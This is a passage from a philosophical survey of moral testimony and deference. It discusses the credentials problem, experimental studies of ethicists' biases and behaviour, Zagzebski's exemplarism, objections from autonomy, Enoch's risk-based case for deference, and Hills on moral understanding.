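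### Recognising a better judge

In "Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem" (2007), Michael Cholbi argues that even if there are moral experts, the people who need them can't identify them, because anyone who can tell whether a piece of moral advice is correct doesn't need it. Pierson and Gibert put a version of this problem to McGrath. A man with a terrible sense of direction can still find out whose directions get him to the station, but a man with terrible moral judgment will probably choose advisers who agree with him, and their judgment will be terrible too.

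McGrath thinks this is a deep problem. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, and people who can't make shoes can tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and last. But the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard give different answers to many moral questions, and McGrath sees no way to tell which is more reliable except by using one's own moral judgment. She adds that morality differs from other subjects only in degree. If moral theorists all came to agree, it would be easier to identify the experts. Unrest is also some evidence that a society is unjust, but it is weak evidence, since slaveholding societies could be quiet for decades and abolition sometimes came with a war.

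Cholbi's dilemma leaves out people who can recognise a good answer but could not have produced it. Someone stuck on a crossword clue often sees at once that a friend's suggestion is right, and moral conversation can work the same way. Eleanor might not have noticed that she was being unfair to her sister, yet see it as soon as her friend points it out. If this happens often enough, she has grounds for trusting her friend on questions where she can't follow the reasons. This method relies on Eleanor's own judgment being fairly good, so it does little for the woman whose elders taught her to obey her brothers. But it can help most people looking for moral advice, since they are neither experts nor hopeless judges.

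The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues from the lack of an independent check that moral philosophers have no expertise in moral intuition. Experts in chess win games, and experts in mathematics produce valid proofs, but a moral philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication doesn't later find out that she was right. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, replies that Ryberg's conditions are too strict, because they would also rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law. Law seems the best comparison. Nobody can settle by observation whether a statute is constitutional, yet people still think experienced judges are better than they are at answering the question. A higher court can correct a judge, but only by exercising more legal judgment. Lawyers do at least agree about which court's decision is final, while people with moral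 disagreements have no such court.

Sherman looks for bad judges instead of good ones. McGrath has conceded that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgment. Money distorts people's judgment about plenty of other things, so it is reasonable to expect the same here, even though no independent moral test shows that it does. False beliefs can also be a sign of a worse judge. Many defenders of slavery believed claims about race that anyone can now find to be untrue. McGrath doubts that any present controversy has one side so clearly biased or mistaken. Sherman tentatively argues that some supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between the sexes can claim this kind of advantage over their opponents.

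Eleanor can use this method without knowing the answer to her question. Her uncle sells animals for a living, which is a reason to discount his opinion that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Her friend may have a stake too, since someone who has gone without meat for fifteen years would not want to discover that it was unnecessary. The most useful opinion might come from someone who came to think that eating meat is wrong when that conclusion would cost her money, such as a livestock farmer.

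### Whether training in ethics is a credential

A degree in moral philosophy seems to be the closest thing to an official qualification in moral expertise. Singer once proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these conditions. Professors of moral philosophy meet them as fully as anyone could, and they still disagree with their own colleagues about moral questions.

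Surveys show how much philosophers disagree. Singh cites one by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 25.9% of professional philosophers favoured deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results), 23.6% favoured consequentialism (the view that only results matter), 18.2% favoured virtue ethics and 32.3% gave some other answer. In the 2020 edition of the survey, about 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat is ordinarily permissible, and about 45% towards the view that it is not. Whichever side is right, fewer than half of these philosophers gave the right answer. If Eleanor knows only that her friend teaches philosophy, she has almost no reason to take her friend's word about meat.

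This conclusion applies only to questions on which philosophers are evenly divided. They agree almost completely that slavery is wrong. Even on a divided question, some of them may be excellent judges, though we can't tell which from their job title. An argument from Singh's paper on moral realism can be adapted to this question. Singh points out that philosophers also disagree about whether there are objective moral facts, so someone who infers from expert disagreement that there are none undermines his own position. Philosophers disagree about moral authority too, so if expert disagreement showed that nobody was a better judge than anybody else, the people who draw that conclusion would have no special claim to be believed about it.

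Psychologists and philosophers have tried to test moral judgment without assuming which answers are right. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case you can save them by turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. People who read about pushing the man first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly than those who read about turning it first. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards.

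If someone's answer about whether to turn the trolley depends on which story she heard first, we can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether turning it is right. Tests like this are therefore a partial exception to McGrath's point about independent checks. They can reveal that a judge is unreliable, but passing them would not show that she is reliable, since a fanatic might give the same wrong answers in any order.

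In a later study, "Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection" (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the very issues in question did no better. Rini replies in "How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise" (2015) that these experiments use cases philosophers already know well, so philosophers and laypeople are not doing the same task. A philosopher may be recalling what she has said about trolleys before, while a layperson is thinking about them for the first time. Rini's objection to the comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why a long-held opinion should change with the order of the questions. In "Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments" (2022), Joachim Horvath and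 Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. Training seems to help only a little.

For "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records or direct observation. The ethicists did not behave better overall. The gap between opinion and conduct was most striking for eating meat. Of the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said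 they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, which was not detectably different from the figures for the other philosophers (33%) and the other professors (45%).

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they judged more strictly and reported doing less.

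McGrath compares such findings to the case of doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose habits don't make anyone doubt that smoking is bad for the lungs. The comparison works for moral judgment, since the ethicists may have been right about meat but too weak-willed to stop eating it. If Eleanor wants to know whether eating meat is wrong, a friend who thinks it is but eats it anyway might be as good a source as a friend who abstains. The friend's conduct would count against her mainly if it suggested that she didn't believe what she said. But people who look for moral authorities usually also want someone whose example they can follow, and a doctorate doesn't show that a person sets a good example.

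Comparing professors can't show what studying ethics does to a person, because ethicists may have differed from their colleagues before they studied it. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer ran a controlled experiment, published in 2020, in which they assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. They also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while among the rest it stayed at 52%. Teaching ethics can therefore change what people believe and what they buy. These results don't show whether the students' judgment improved, and someone who thinks eating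 meat is fine will say that it got worse.

### Admiration as a way of finding authorities

People trust a friend on a moral question because they admire her, and they rarely ask about her qualifications first. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, bases an ethical theory on admiration. She defines moral concepts by pointing directly to exemplars, whom people identify through reflective admiration. Just as people could point to water and call it "that stuff" before anyone knew what it was made of, they can say that good people are people like her before they have a theory of goodness.

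If this works, it avoids Cholbi's dilemma, because Eleanor can recognise a wise person without knowing the answer to the question she wants to ask. The admiration has to be reflective, so she must see whether it lasts as she learns more. She might admire a colleague's generosity until she notices that he gives only when others are watching. Zagzebski argues that people have the same kind of reason to trust their emotions as to trust their eyes and memories, since they can't check any of these from outside.

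McGrath's interview suggests that admiring someone can either correct a moral belief or support a mistaken one. American opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly during the 1990s, and McGrath thinks this happened partly because well-loved public figures came out as gay. People whom arguments had not persuaded began to doubt that homosexuality could be so bad, because they already admired these figures. But McGrath also observes that when a whole society accepts a wrongful practice, many otherwise good people take part in it, and their participation is some evidence that there is nothing wrong with it. The kindest person in a slaveholding town might well have owned slaves, so admiring that person could have made slavery seem acceptable.

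Alex and colleagues raise this worry against Zagzebski. A prejudiced person usually can't see her prejudice, and prejudices are hard to shift. When someone she looks down on says something that conflicts with her beliefs, the easiest way for her to restore harmony is to distrust the speaker. Her prejudice then survives her reflection and affects whom she counts as an authority. Alex and colleagues think the problem is worse in groups. If a community is biased against women and the bias survives the community's reflection, then on Zagzebski's account its members could be justified in distrusting a female scientist, even when there is evidence that they are wrong about her. They would miss truths she could have told them and would also wrong her.

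Zagzebski accepts that prejudice is a serious problem but thinks it supports her view. Outsiders are usually the ones who reveal a group's biases, so prejudice makes it more important to trust people whose experience differs from one's own. She has also argued against what she calls communal epistemic egoism, in which a community gives no weight to what other communities believe. If a belief is rational, she says, rational people elsewhere should in principle be able to recognise that it is. A community therefore needs a reason to dismiss how outsiders see it.

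This reply shows that Zagzebski's theory doesn't justify prejudice, but it is less clear that the theory would help a prejudiced person who tried to follow it. Under the theory, other considerations can easily defeat the initial trust owed to outsiders. A man who sincerely thinks that women exaggerate already has such a consideration, and he will use it whenever a woman tells him he is wrong. Peter avoids this only because he already suspects that he is the one who misses things.

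The reply does, however, suggest the useful habit of asking who disagrees with the people one has chosen as authorities out of admiration, and particularly whether those harmed by a practice do. In a slaveholding town, that would have meant asking the slaves. People tend to admire those who are well known, well spoken and rather like themselves, whereas the equal trust Zagzebski starts from extends to everyone, including people nobody has thought of admiring.

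### When power and wisdom separate

Coady, a philosopher and a Catholic, agrees with Zagzebski in rejecting epistemic egoism but thinks she relies too heavily on trust. In his view, a community may cede some authority to its wise members, but the people who hold office in its institutions are not always wise, and sometimes they lack even the knowledge their office requires. They also see themselves as guardians of the institution, which tempts them to protect its reputation at the expense of justice.

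Coady's main example is the sexual abuse of children by Catholic clergy. Ordinary Catholics trusted the Church's leaders to know what was right and to tell the truth about what they had done. The leaders concealed the abuse, and some of them justified this as necessary to preserve the Church's authority. Parents' trust in priests made things worse, because people were reluctant to believe that a priest could commit such crimes. Coady adds that religion is not uniquely to blame. The Australian royal commission on child abuse also investigated the Scouts and the YMCA, and British inquiries into the crimes of the entertainer Jimmy Savile examined the BBC and public hospitals.

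Coady recommends selective mistrust, which many Catholics already practise. He cites surveys in which 83% of sexually active Catholic women who attended church at least weekly used a form of contraception that the Vatican forbids. These women stayed in the Church without accepting everything it taught. Coady thinks Zagzebski too often treats a community's authority as something to accept entirely or abandon, when a member can also stay and try to change what the community believes.

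Zagzebski replies that a member of the Church may conscientiously conclude that it is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. If the member concludes this very often, her general trust in the Church will weaken, as it should. Zagzebski adds that communities must listen to dissent from within and criticism from outside. But she defends institutions because she thinks moral insights would not last without them. She also does not think democracy would solve the problem, since democratic institutions become corrupt in the same ways.

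These points answer the charge that her theory demands all-or-nothing obedience, but they leave a believer to work out when to be suspicious. Sherman's method for spotting bad judges helps here, because an institution's leaders have an obvious stake in some questions and hardly any in others. A bishop may understand forgiveness better than anyone in his diocese, and a parishioner can reasonably defer to him about whether to make peace with her brother. She has much less reason to believe him when he says it would be wrong to open the diocese's files to the police.

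## The objection from autonomy

Even if the parishioner has good grounds for thinking that her bishop understands forgiveness better than she does, she may feel that she has to decide for herself whether to make peace with her brother. People who share this feeling often say that deferring to the bishop would mean giving up her autonomy. The word "autonomy" originally described self-governing states, and English writers began to apply it to individuals only in the nineteenth century. Zagzebski (2023), in *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme*, the Hungarian translation of a 2016 essay, complains that the word now covers a mixture of ideals, including Stoic self-sufficiency, existentialist authenticity and, most of all, independence. She says that authority seems to conflict with the idea that each person is the highest authority over herself. Many people infer that accepting someone else's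 authority is as wrong as imposing one's own, because a person who accepts it isn't directing herself as she should.

### Four ideals

One of these ideals is self-reliance. Its defender can argue that an adult ought to settle moral questions by her own judgment alone. If the parishioner believes she should forgive her brother because the bishop thinks so, she has settled the question by his judgment, so she ought not to form the belief that way. The first premise is hard to defend, because nobody follows such a rule on other subjects. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Maslov quotes, describes a completely autonomous knower as someone who accepts nothing on another person's word, even with evidence that the speaker is reliable. Such a person couldn't know her own date of birth. The objector therefore has to explain why self-reliance matters for moral questions in particular.

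For Immanuel Kant, by contrast, the will is autonomous when it is a law to itself, so that moral requirements bind a person because her own reason lays them down. The objection then starts from the premise that only a law from her own reason can morally bind the parishioner. If she thinks she must forgive because the bishop says so, she takes the law from him, and her will is heteronomous, Kant's word for a will governed by something outside it. But if the bishop is only telling her what the law requires, it doesn't follow that she takes the law from him. A member of parliament may ask a clerk what a tax law requires of her, and it is still a law that she helped to pass. The objection does apply if the parishioner thinks that forgiving is her duty simply because the bishop has commanded it.

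Others can argue that a person's moral convictions ought to express her own character and concerns, and that the parishioner ought not to take a conviction from the bishop because it would express his. Fileva discusses a proposal by Andreas Mogensen, who suggests that moral beliefs based on testimony seem problematic because they are inauthentic. She replies that authenticity matters only once a person has met the demands of morality. If deferring would keep the parishioner from wronging her brother, it would be strange to refuse for the sake of being more fully herself. A conviction can also start with someone else and become one's own. Most honest people, for example, first heard from their parents that lying was wrong.

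Autonomy can also mean governing oneself by reflection. On this ideal, a person ought to decide what to believe by reflecting on her reasons. The objection is that someone who takes the bishop's word has stopped reflecting and so has stopped governing herself. Zagzebski accepts the ideal but denies that someone who defers must have stopped reflecting.

### Self-governance as a reason to defer

A self-governing person aims, among other things, to get moral questions right, and she ought to pursue her aims by the best means she can find. If the parishioner reflects conscientiously and judges that the bishop is more likely than she is to be right about forgiveness, the best means is to believe him. Her own reflection then gives her reason to defer, and she would govern herself worse by refusing. In the final chapter of her book, Zagzebski calls conscientious self-reflection the fundamental norm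 of autonomy. She concludes that autonomy is compatible with authority and even entails it.

Raz had used the same strategy to defend political authority. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that authority conflicts with autonomy, and that anarchism is therefore the only acceptable political arrangement. Raz started from Wolff's premise that each person is the highest authority over herself, and argued that such a person can have good reason to follow the law. Zagzebski thinks anyone who finds Raz's defence of the state compatible with autonomy should say the same about her defence of moral authority.

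She gives a similar reply to people who say that everyone must follow their own conscience. If conscience is a separate inner power, like the voice that Socrates said held him back from wrongdoing, it may well conflict with an authority, but then it is unclear why it should have the last word. If conscience is a person's best judgment, all things considered, it can't conflict with an authority whom that judgment has picked out. This is right but incomplete, because the parishioner may have two judgments that conflict. She may judge that the bishop is wiser than she is about forgiveness, and also that her brother doesn't deserve it. Both judgments are hers, and whether the first should replace the second depends on the argument about preemption.

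Zagzebski denies that Kant supports self-reliance, and Cottingham agrees. Their reading fits Kant's account of the will, because people may differ in how well they understand the moral law even if reason gives it. It is harder to reconcile with his essay on enlightenment, which urges people to use their own understanding without another's guidance and mocks those who let a pastor have a conscience for them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he also says that imitation has no place in morality, and that we must compare even the Christ of the gospels with our own ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as good. Zagzebski could accept this last point, since she too expects people to recognise exemplars for themselves. She could add that Kant's essay blames the followers for laziness and cowardice, and that someone who defers after careful thought shows neither.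 Still, Kant seems unlikely to have told the parishioner to defer to the bishop.

### Whether Zagzebski changes the subject

Critics may suspect that Zagzebski reconciles autonomy with authority only by redefining autonomy. Maslov reports that she defines it as the right or ideal of being subject to nothing except one's own rational will. This is closer to Kant's use of the word than self-reliance is. But an argument that starts from this definition won't persuade someone who values self-reliance for its own sake.

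In *Epistemic Authority and Autonomy of the Epistemic Subject*, Igor Gasparov uses a narrower definition, on which a person is autonomous about a subject if she can form her own view on most questions in it and has a right to her own view on all of them. She then has no authority on that subject except herself. People need authorities on subjects about which they are not autonomous, and Gasparov argues that they often can't tell whom to ask. In one of his examples, a biology teacher tells a schoolboy flatly that life evolved by natural processes. One of the boy's parents, an expert on the dispute between evolutionists and creationists, has always told him that neither side has conclusive proof. The boy has no obvious way to choose between these two authorities.

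Maslov replies that Gasparov confuses autonomy with knowledge of a subject. For Maslov, autonomy is the ability to make judgments and to give or withdraw trust. The boy has that ability, and his upbringing has also taught him some standards for deciding whom to trust. Maslov adds that nobody can lose this kind of autonomy without losing the ability to judge. This makes Zagzebski's theory consistent, but it also makes autonomy very easy to have. The woman whose elders taught her to obey her brothers has the ability too, and she uses it whenever she believes them. People who think her upbringing damaged her autonomy must mean something else by the word. Maslov does call a person heteronomous when she accepts a norm under pressure and experiences it as foreign, but this woman doesn't experience the elders' teaching that way.

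Gasparov also thinks that if a moral authority changes her view of abortion or the death penalty, her followers are not justified in changing theirs unless they can understand how the change is connected with the truth. By contrast, when astronomers decided that Pluto was not a planet, other people reasonably followed them. Zagzebski's theory doesn't require followers of a moral authority to understand this connection, since it makes their reason independent of what the authority believes. Gasparov prefers the traditional model of religious authority, in which leaders keep their authority only while they teach the truth. Medieval church law, for instance, allowed the pope to be judged only if he strayed from the faith.

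His demand seems too strong, because followers who could trace the connection between a moral view and its truth would have little need for an authority. But his example helps explain why deference can look like a failure of self-government. Someone who would change sides on the death penalty overnight, without hearing a reason, hardly seems to have a view of her own. A conscientious follower would want to know what had changed the authority's mind. She should also become less confident in the authority, who must have been wrong either before the change or after it.

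### Whether morality demands more autonomy than other subjects

People can govern themselves well or badly on any subject, so the general ideal of self-governance can't explain why deferring to others about the ethics of eating meat seems worse than deferring about physics. *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* (Driver 2006) takes up this difference. Fileva cites Driver for the view that moral deference seems inappropriate because it is incompatible with autonomy. But Driver also compares morality with art, and taking a critic's word about a symphony seems odd too. If the loss of autonomy explains both reactions, it doesn't explain what is special about morality.

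Fileva considers the suggestion that morality is special because it is the domain of free and responsible agents. In reply, she distinguishes direct autonomy, which a person exercises when she settles a question herself, from indirect autonomy, which she exercises when she chooses whom to trust about it. A parent who follows a holistic healer's advice instead of a doctor's exercises only indirect autonomy, but she remains responsible for what happens to her child. Fileva's point is that responsibility is no reason to demand direct autonomy, because indirect autonomy is enough for it.

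Fileva also observes that people often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain. Someone may feel sure that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley without being able to say why it is worse than turning the trolley towards him. Such a person in effect defers to her own intuition, and few people object. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks autonomy requires a person to work out her reasons. It is weaker against someone who values authenticity, because an unexplained intuition, unlike the bishop's opinion, still comes from the person's own experience and character.

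Jones and Schroeter (2016) argue in *Moral Expertise* that the usual objections to deferring on moral questions fail. They think these objections look stronger than they are because philosophers concentrate on verdicts about what is right, all things considered. When the women in Peter's household tell him that an applicant's remark was demeaning, he can take their word for it and still have to decide whether to say anything to the man, and whether one bad remark is reason enough to refuse him the room. Peter defers about one consideration and does most of the judging himself. Eleanor gives up more, because accepting that eating meat is wrong comes close to settling what she should do.

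### One act of deference and a lifelong habit

Eleanor nevertheless asks one friend one question. She chose the friend, can explain why, and can reconsider the question later. If she is wrong about meat, people can fairly ask whether she chose her adviser carefully. So in a single case, choosing whom to trust seems to preserve most of her responsibility.

A lifetime of deference is different. Fileva quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who spends decades serving Lord Darlington and trusting in his wisdom. After Lord Darlington turns out to have been badly misguided, Stevens reflects that his employer at least chose his own path, whereas "I can't even say I made my own mistakes". Earlier in the novel, Lord Darlington has him dismiss two maids because they are Jewish. When the housekeeper protests that this is wrong, Stevens replies that his lordship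 is better placed to judge such things, which is close to the truth justification.

Stevens exercised indirect autonomy, since he chose to trust Lord Darlington and went on trusting him. He is also still responsible for what he did to the maids. He went wrong partly because he stopped collecting evidence about Lord Darlington's judgment. Enoch could assess his colleague's judgment by comparing it with his own. Someone who defers about everything no longer has views of her own to compare with her authority's, so her evidence that he is reliable grows outdated. If he becomes vain or falls in with bad company, she may be slow to notice. Anyone who wants to keep choosing well whom to trust therefore has to keep doing some moral thinking of her own.

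In *A Case for Conservatism*, which Fileva discusses, John Kekes defends a way of life in which people regularly rely on moral authorities. He thinks people recognise an authority when they realise that their own judgment is defective and the authority's is better, and that some of them may flourish by living this way. Fileva replies that others will be born into such a society without choosing it. They will feel pressure to defer even when they can see the truth better than the authority can, and she doubts that such pressure is compatible with an adult's dignity. Her reply counts against making people defer, but not against freely consulting a wise aunt for thirty years, especially if the aunt explains herself.

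Explanations make a difference because an authority can do more than supply beliefs. Popowicz (2019) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility* that people also rely on authorities as teachers, guides and intellectual collaborators. A good teacher tells her students what to believe at first but helps them get better at thinking for themselves. After thirty years of conversations with her aunt, the niece might be a better judge than she would have become alone.

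### The risk to other people

Stevens laments that the mistakes he made were not his own, but the maids lost their jobs because of one of them. Autonomy usually protects a person's right to run her own life, even badly. But moral mistakes mostly harm other people, and David Enoch bases his argument for deference on this in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If a moral expert is less likely than I am to be mistaken, following her judgment reduces that risk, so deferring is sometimes permissible, admirable and even obligatory. If I refuse to defer because I value my autonomy, I increase other people's risk of being wronged to preserve a good that only I enjoy.

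Nadia manages a care home and often has to decide whether it would be wrong to override a resident's wishes. For example, a man has asked her not to tell his daughter that he is ill, and the daughter asks her directly. Nadia's deputy, Owen, knows the same facts. Suppose that Nadia gets 20 in 100 such questions wrong and Owen gets 10 wrong, that their errors are independent, and that each mistaken decision wrongs one resident. Over 100 questions, they will both be wrong on 2 and will disagree on 26, of which Owen will be right on 18 and Nadia on 8. Nadia will wrong 20 residents if she always follows her own judgment and 10 if she always follows Owen's.

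Deferring isn't better for everyone, because Nadia would have treated 8 of those 10 residents correctly if she had relied on herself. But she can't tell in advance who they are, and each resident faces half the risk if she follows Owen. She would do less harm by relying on herself, though, if Owen's mistakes were on average more than twice as serious as hers.

Many pessimists can accept this result. Hills allows for exceptions, and Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, which she compares to treating deference as guilty until proven innocent. She agrees that high stakes can overturn the presumption. But this may concede more than it seems to, because most moral questions concern how to treat other people, and Enoch's argument then applies whenever someone knows of a better judge and has time to ask. A pessimist can reply that people seldom know of a better judge. If Nadia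 and Owen are equally good judges, as Davia and Palmira suppose John and Stephanie to be, each will wrong 20 residents, so Nadia gains nothing by deferring.

Pessimists can also say that other things are not equal, because Nadia would improve with practice. Suppose she makes 100 of these decisions a year, and a year of relying on herself would reduce her errors from 20 to 8. She would wrong 10 more residents than Owen in the first year and 2 fewer in each later year, so it would take five more years to make up for the first. Some of the residents she wronged would not live to benefit. She could get much of the same practice by writing down her own verdict before she asks Owen, discussing the cases where they differ, and then doing what he thinks right. This would also preserve much of her autonomy, since she would still think every case through. Her improvement requires wronging the additional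 residents only if she can learn nothing from decisions that aren't finally hers.

However, this arrangement reveals a gap in Enoch's argument. Nadia can reduce the risk to the residents by acting on Owen's judgment while still thinking he is wrong. The argument therefore needs a further premise about belief to support moral deference in the sense of believing what Owen believes. The truth justification supplies one, because the record that makes it safer to act on Owen's view also makes his view more likely to be true. Nadia might reasonably think that he is probably right about the daughter and still feel that telling her would betray the old man.

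Finally, a pessimist may argue that Nadia would lose moral understanding and virtue by deferring. These are real goods, but a resident might wonder why he should bear a greater risk so that his manager can become more virtuous.

### What someone who defers owes to others

Fileva rejects explanations of the unease that concern only the person who defers, including the one from autonomy. She argues instead that people are committed to what she calls collective moral governance, in which every competent adult has a duty to use her own moral judgment and help steer the community in the right direction. On her view, you fail to do your share if you let a friend work out for you whether a war is just, whereas nobody minds if you let her work out the tip in a restaurant, even out of laziness. Physics is different because people don't expect to find the truth about atoms by asking everyone.

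Fileva illustrates the duty with two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, Williams and Bates, who talk to the king on the night before a battle without recognising him. When the king says his cause is just, Williams answers that they don't know that, and Bates says they needn't ask, because their obedience would clear them of any guilt. They obey the king and suspend their own moral judgment rather than defer to his. Fileva thinks they would do their full part only by judging the war for themselves and objecting if they found it unjust.

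Fileva's objection is about what people owe to one another, though it may sound like a defence of autonomy. A castaway who finds a trunk of sermons and believes every word has no community to let down, so Fileva has no reason to object, though someone who values self-reliance will object to the castaway's deference as much as to Eleanor's. A hermit who thinks every moral question through but never tells anyone his conclusions is fully autonomous, yet he contributes nothing to collective moral governance.

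Fileva's claim that a community does better when everyone contributes is plausible under some conditions. The majority of nine coin judges, each as good as Daniel, was right as often as Ruth, but only because they judged independently. If eight of them repeat what the ninth says, the majority will be right no more often than Daniel. If all nine repeat what Ruth says, they will do as well as before, so deference does a group little harm when its authority is very good. But when everyone follows one person, nobody is left to notice her mistakes. Fileva points out that the authority may turn out to be selfish or bad, and that even the wisest person can't take in every perspective that matters.

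Eleanor can do her share of the moral thinking and still defer, as long as she keeps her own judgment separate from her friend's. If someone at dinner asks what she thinks about eating meat, she can say that it never seemed wrong to her, that a friend whose judgment she trusts is sure that it is, and that she now believes her friend. The others then learn about both judgments and don't count the friend's opinion twice. In Hills's story, however, Eleanor has little of her own to report. If Fileva is right, Eleanor ought to have thought about eating meat before asking her friend.

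Some of this responsibility may fall on the authority. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* argues that moral theories ultimately rest on a common-sense morality that ordinary people already live by. It also argues that even if philosophers have some limited expertise in developing those theories, they should not want other people to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. Eleanor's friend has a similar reason to ask what Eleanor thinks about eating meat before telling her that it is wrong.

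## Understanding, emotion and motive as limits on moral testimony

Suppose a friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, without giving reasons, and Eleanor, who has good grounds for trusting her, believes it. When Eleanor's sister later asks whether eating eggs is wrong too, Eleanor has no idea. When her uncle asks what is wrong with his farm, she can't tell him. Hills, who devised the Eleanor example, can grant that her belief is justified and even that she knows eating meat is wrong. But on Hills's view, Eleanor still lacks moral understanding, because she doesn't grasp why it is wrong.

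### What understanding involves

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer for the sake of a minor pleasure. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation and give it in her own words. She can conclude from the reason alone that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong, and she can supply the reason if she is told only the conclusion. She can also do this in similar cases, so when she hears how caged hens live, she can work out whether it is wrong to buy their eggs. People have these abilities to different degrees. But nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it is wrong, so if eating meat is fine, Eleanor's friend doesn't understand the matter either, however well she argues.

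An assertion doesn't give the hearer these abilities, even if it includes a reason. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2019) describes Emily, an ethics scholar, who tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter believes her, so he now knows why plagiarism is wrong. But he may not see how anyone can steal something that its owner still has. Hills would say he lacks understanding until he works out the connection for himself.

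Hills thinks that acting well requires understanding. Many philosophers hold that an action has moral worth, so that the person deserves moral credit for it, only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he is afraid of losing customers does the right thing but deserves no credit. Eleanor isn't selfish like him, but when she refuses lamb on her friend's word, the suffering of lambs plays no part in her decision.

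Hills makes a similar claim about virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who compared the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule. Hills adds that a virtuous person bases her moral beliefs on her understanding, so merely having it isn't enough. She concludes that people have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony or defer to moral experts.

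This last requirement is a problem for preemption. Suppose Eleanor already understood why eating meat is wrong and then let her friend's belief replace her own reasons. She would keep her abilities, but her belief would no longer rest on them, so on Hills's view she would be worse off. If she had instead become more confident because her friend agreed, her belief would still rest partly on what she understood.

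### Whether testimony gets in the way

It would be better for Eleanor to understand why eating meat is wrong, but it doesn't follow that she was wrong to believe her friend. She had no understanding before they spoke, so believing her friend took none away. She can also go on thinking about it, and people often find it easier to work out why something is true once they know that it is. Hills's argument therefore gives Eleanor a reason to seek understanding as well, but it doesn't give her a reason not to believe her friend.

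A pessimist could reply that people who get an answer tend to stop thinking, like students who look in the back of the textbook. That is probably true of some people, but the remedy is for Eleanor to keep thinking about the ethics of eating meat, which she can do while believing her friend.

Sliwa argues that asking for moral advice can itself be admirable. If Eleanor wants to do what is right and reasonably thinks her friend is a better judge, she has a moral reason to ask, which she fully understands. It would be blameworthy to avoid reliable advice just to earn more credit for her own action. Sliwa compares her to a weak swimmer who sees a child drowning and calls to a friend to jump in. It would be strange to worry that the swimmer had missed a chance to earn full moral credit.

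The comparison is convincing about the decision to ask, but Hills is concerned with what Eleanor does afterwards. Sliwa (2016) answers that an action has moral worth when it is motivated by a concern for doing right together with knowledge that it is right. Eleanor can have both after hearing from her friend. The same condition seems to deny credit to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Sliwa thinks her condition gives an attractive account of his case, but many readers admire Huck because he responds to Jim as a person. Perhaps people can earn credit in either way. Eleanor would then deserve some for wanting to do right, and more if she also cared about the lambs.

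Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, questions whether ordinary requests for advice count against pessimism. In one of Sliwa's examples, a journalist named Anna is about to leave for a dangerous region and asks a friend whether avoiding her family's questions would amount to lying. According to Lewis, pessimists worry about outright beliefs that rest solely on another person's word and last indefinitely, so Anna isn't deferring in their sense if she weighs her friend's answer along with her own reasons. If she has no time to think, or can't trust her judgment, pessimists can agree that she should defer, because they hold only that there is some reason against it. If neither excuse applies and she forms a settled belief purely on her friend's word, Lewis finds her as troubling as Eleanor.

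Even then, some people will not find Anna troubling. Lewis's defence also makes pessimism much narrower, because it allows Eleanor to believe that eating meat is wrong mainly because her friend believes it, as long as she still gives some weight to her own thoughts about her uncle's farm. The arguments about preemption gave the most support to this kind of deference.

### Understanding built in conversation

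Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, accepts that morally worthy action requires understanding but holds that testimony can supply it. Philosophers usually think of testimony as deferential, meaning that the speaker finds something out and the hearer relies on the result. Boyd points out that the hearer always contributes something, if only by making sense of the words. He calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already thinks plays a significant part in how she reaches her new state of mind.

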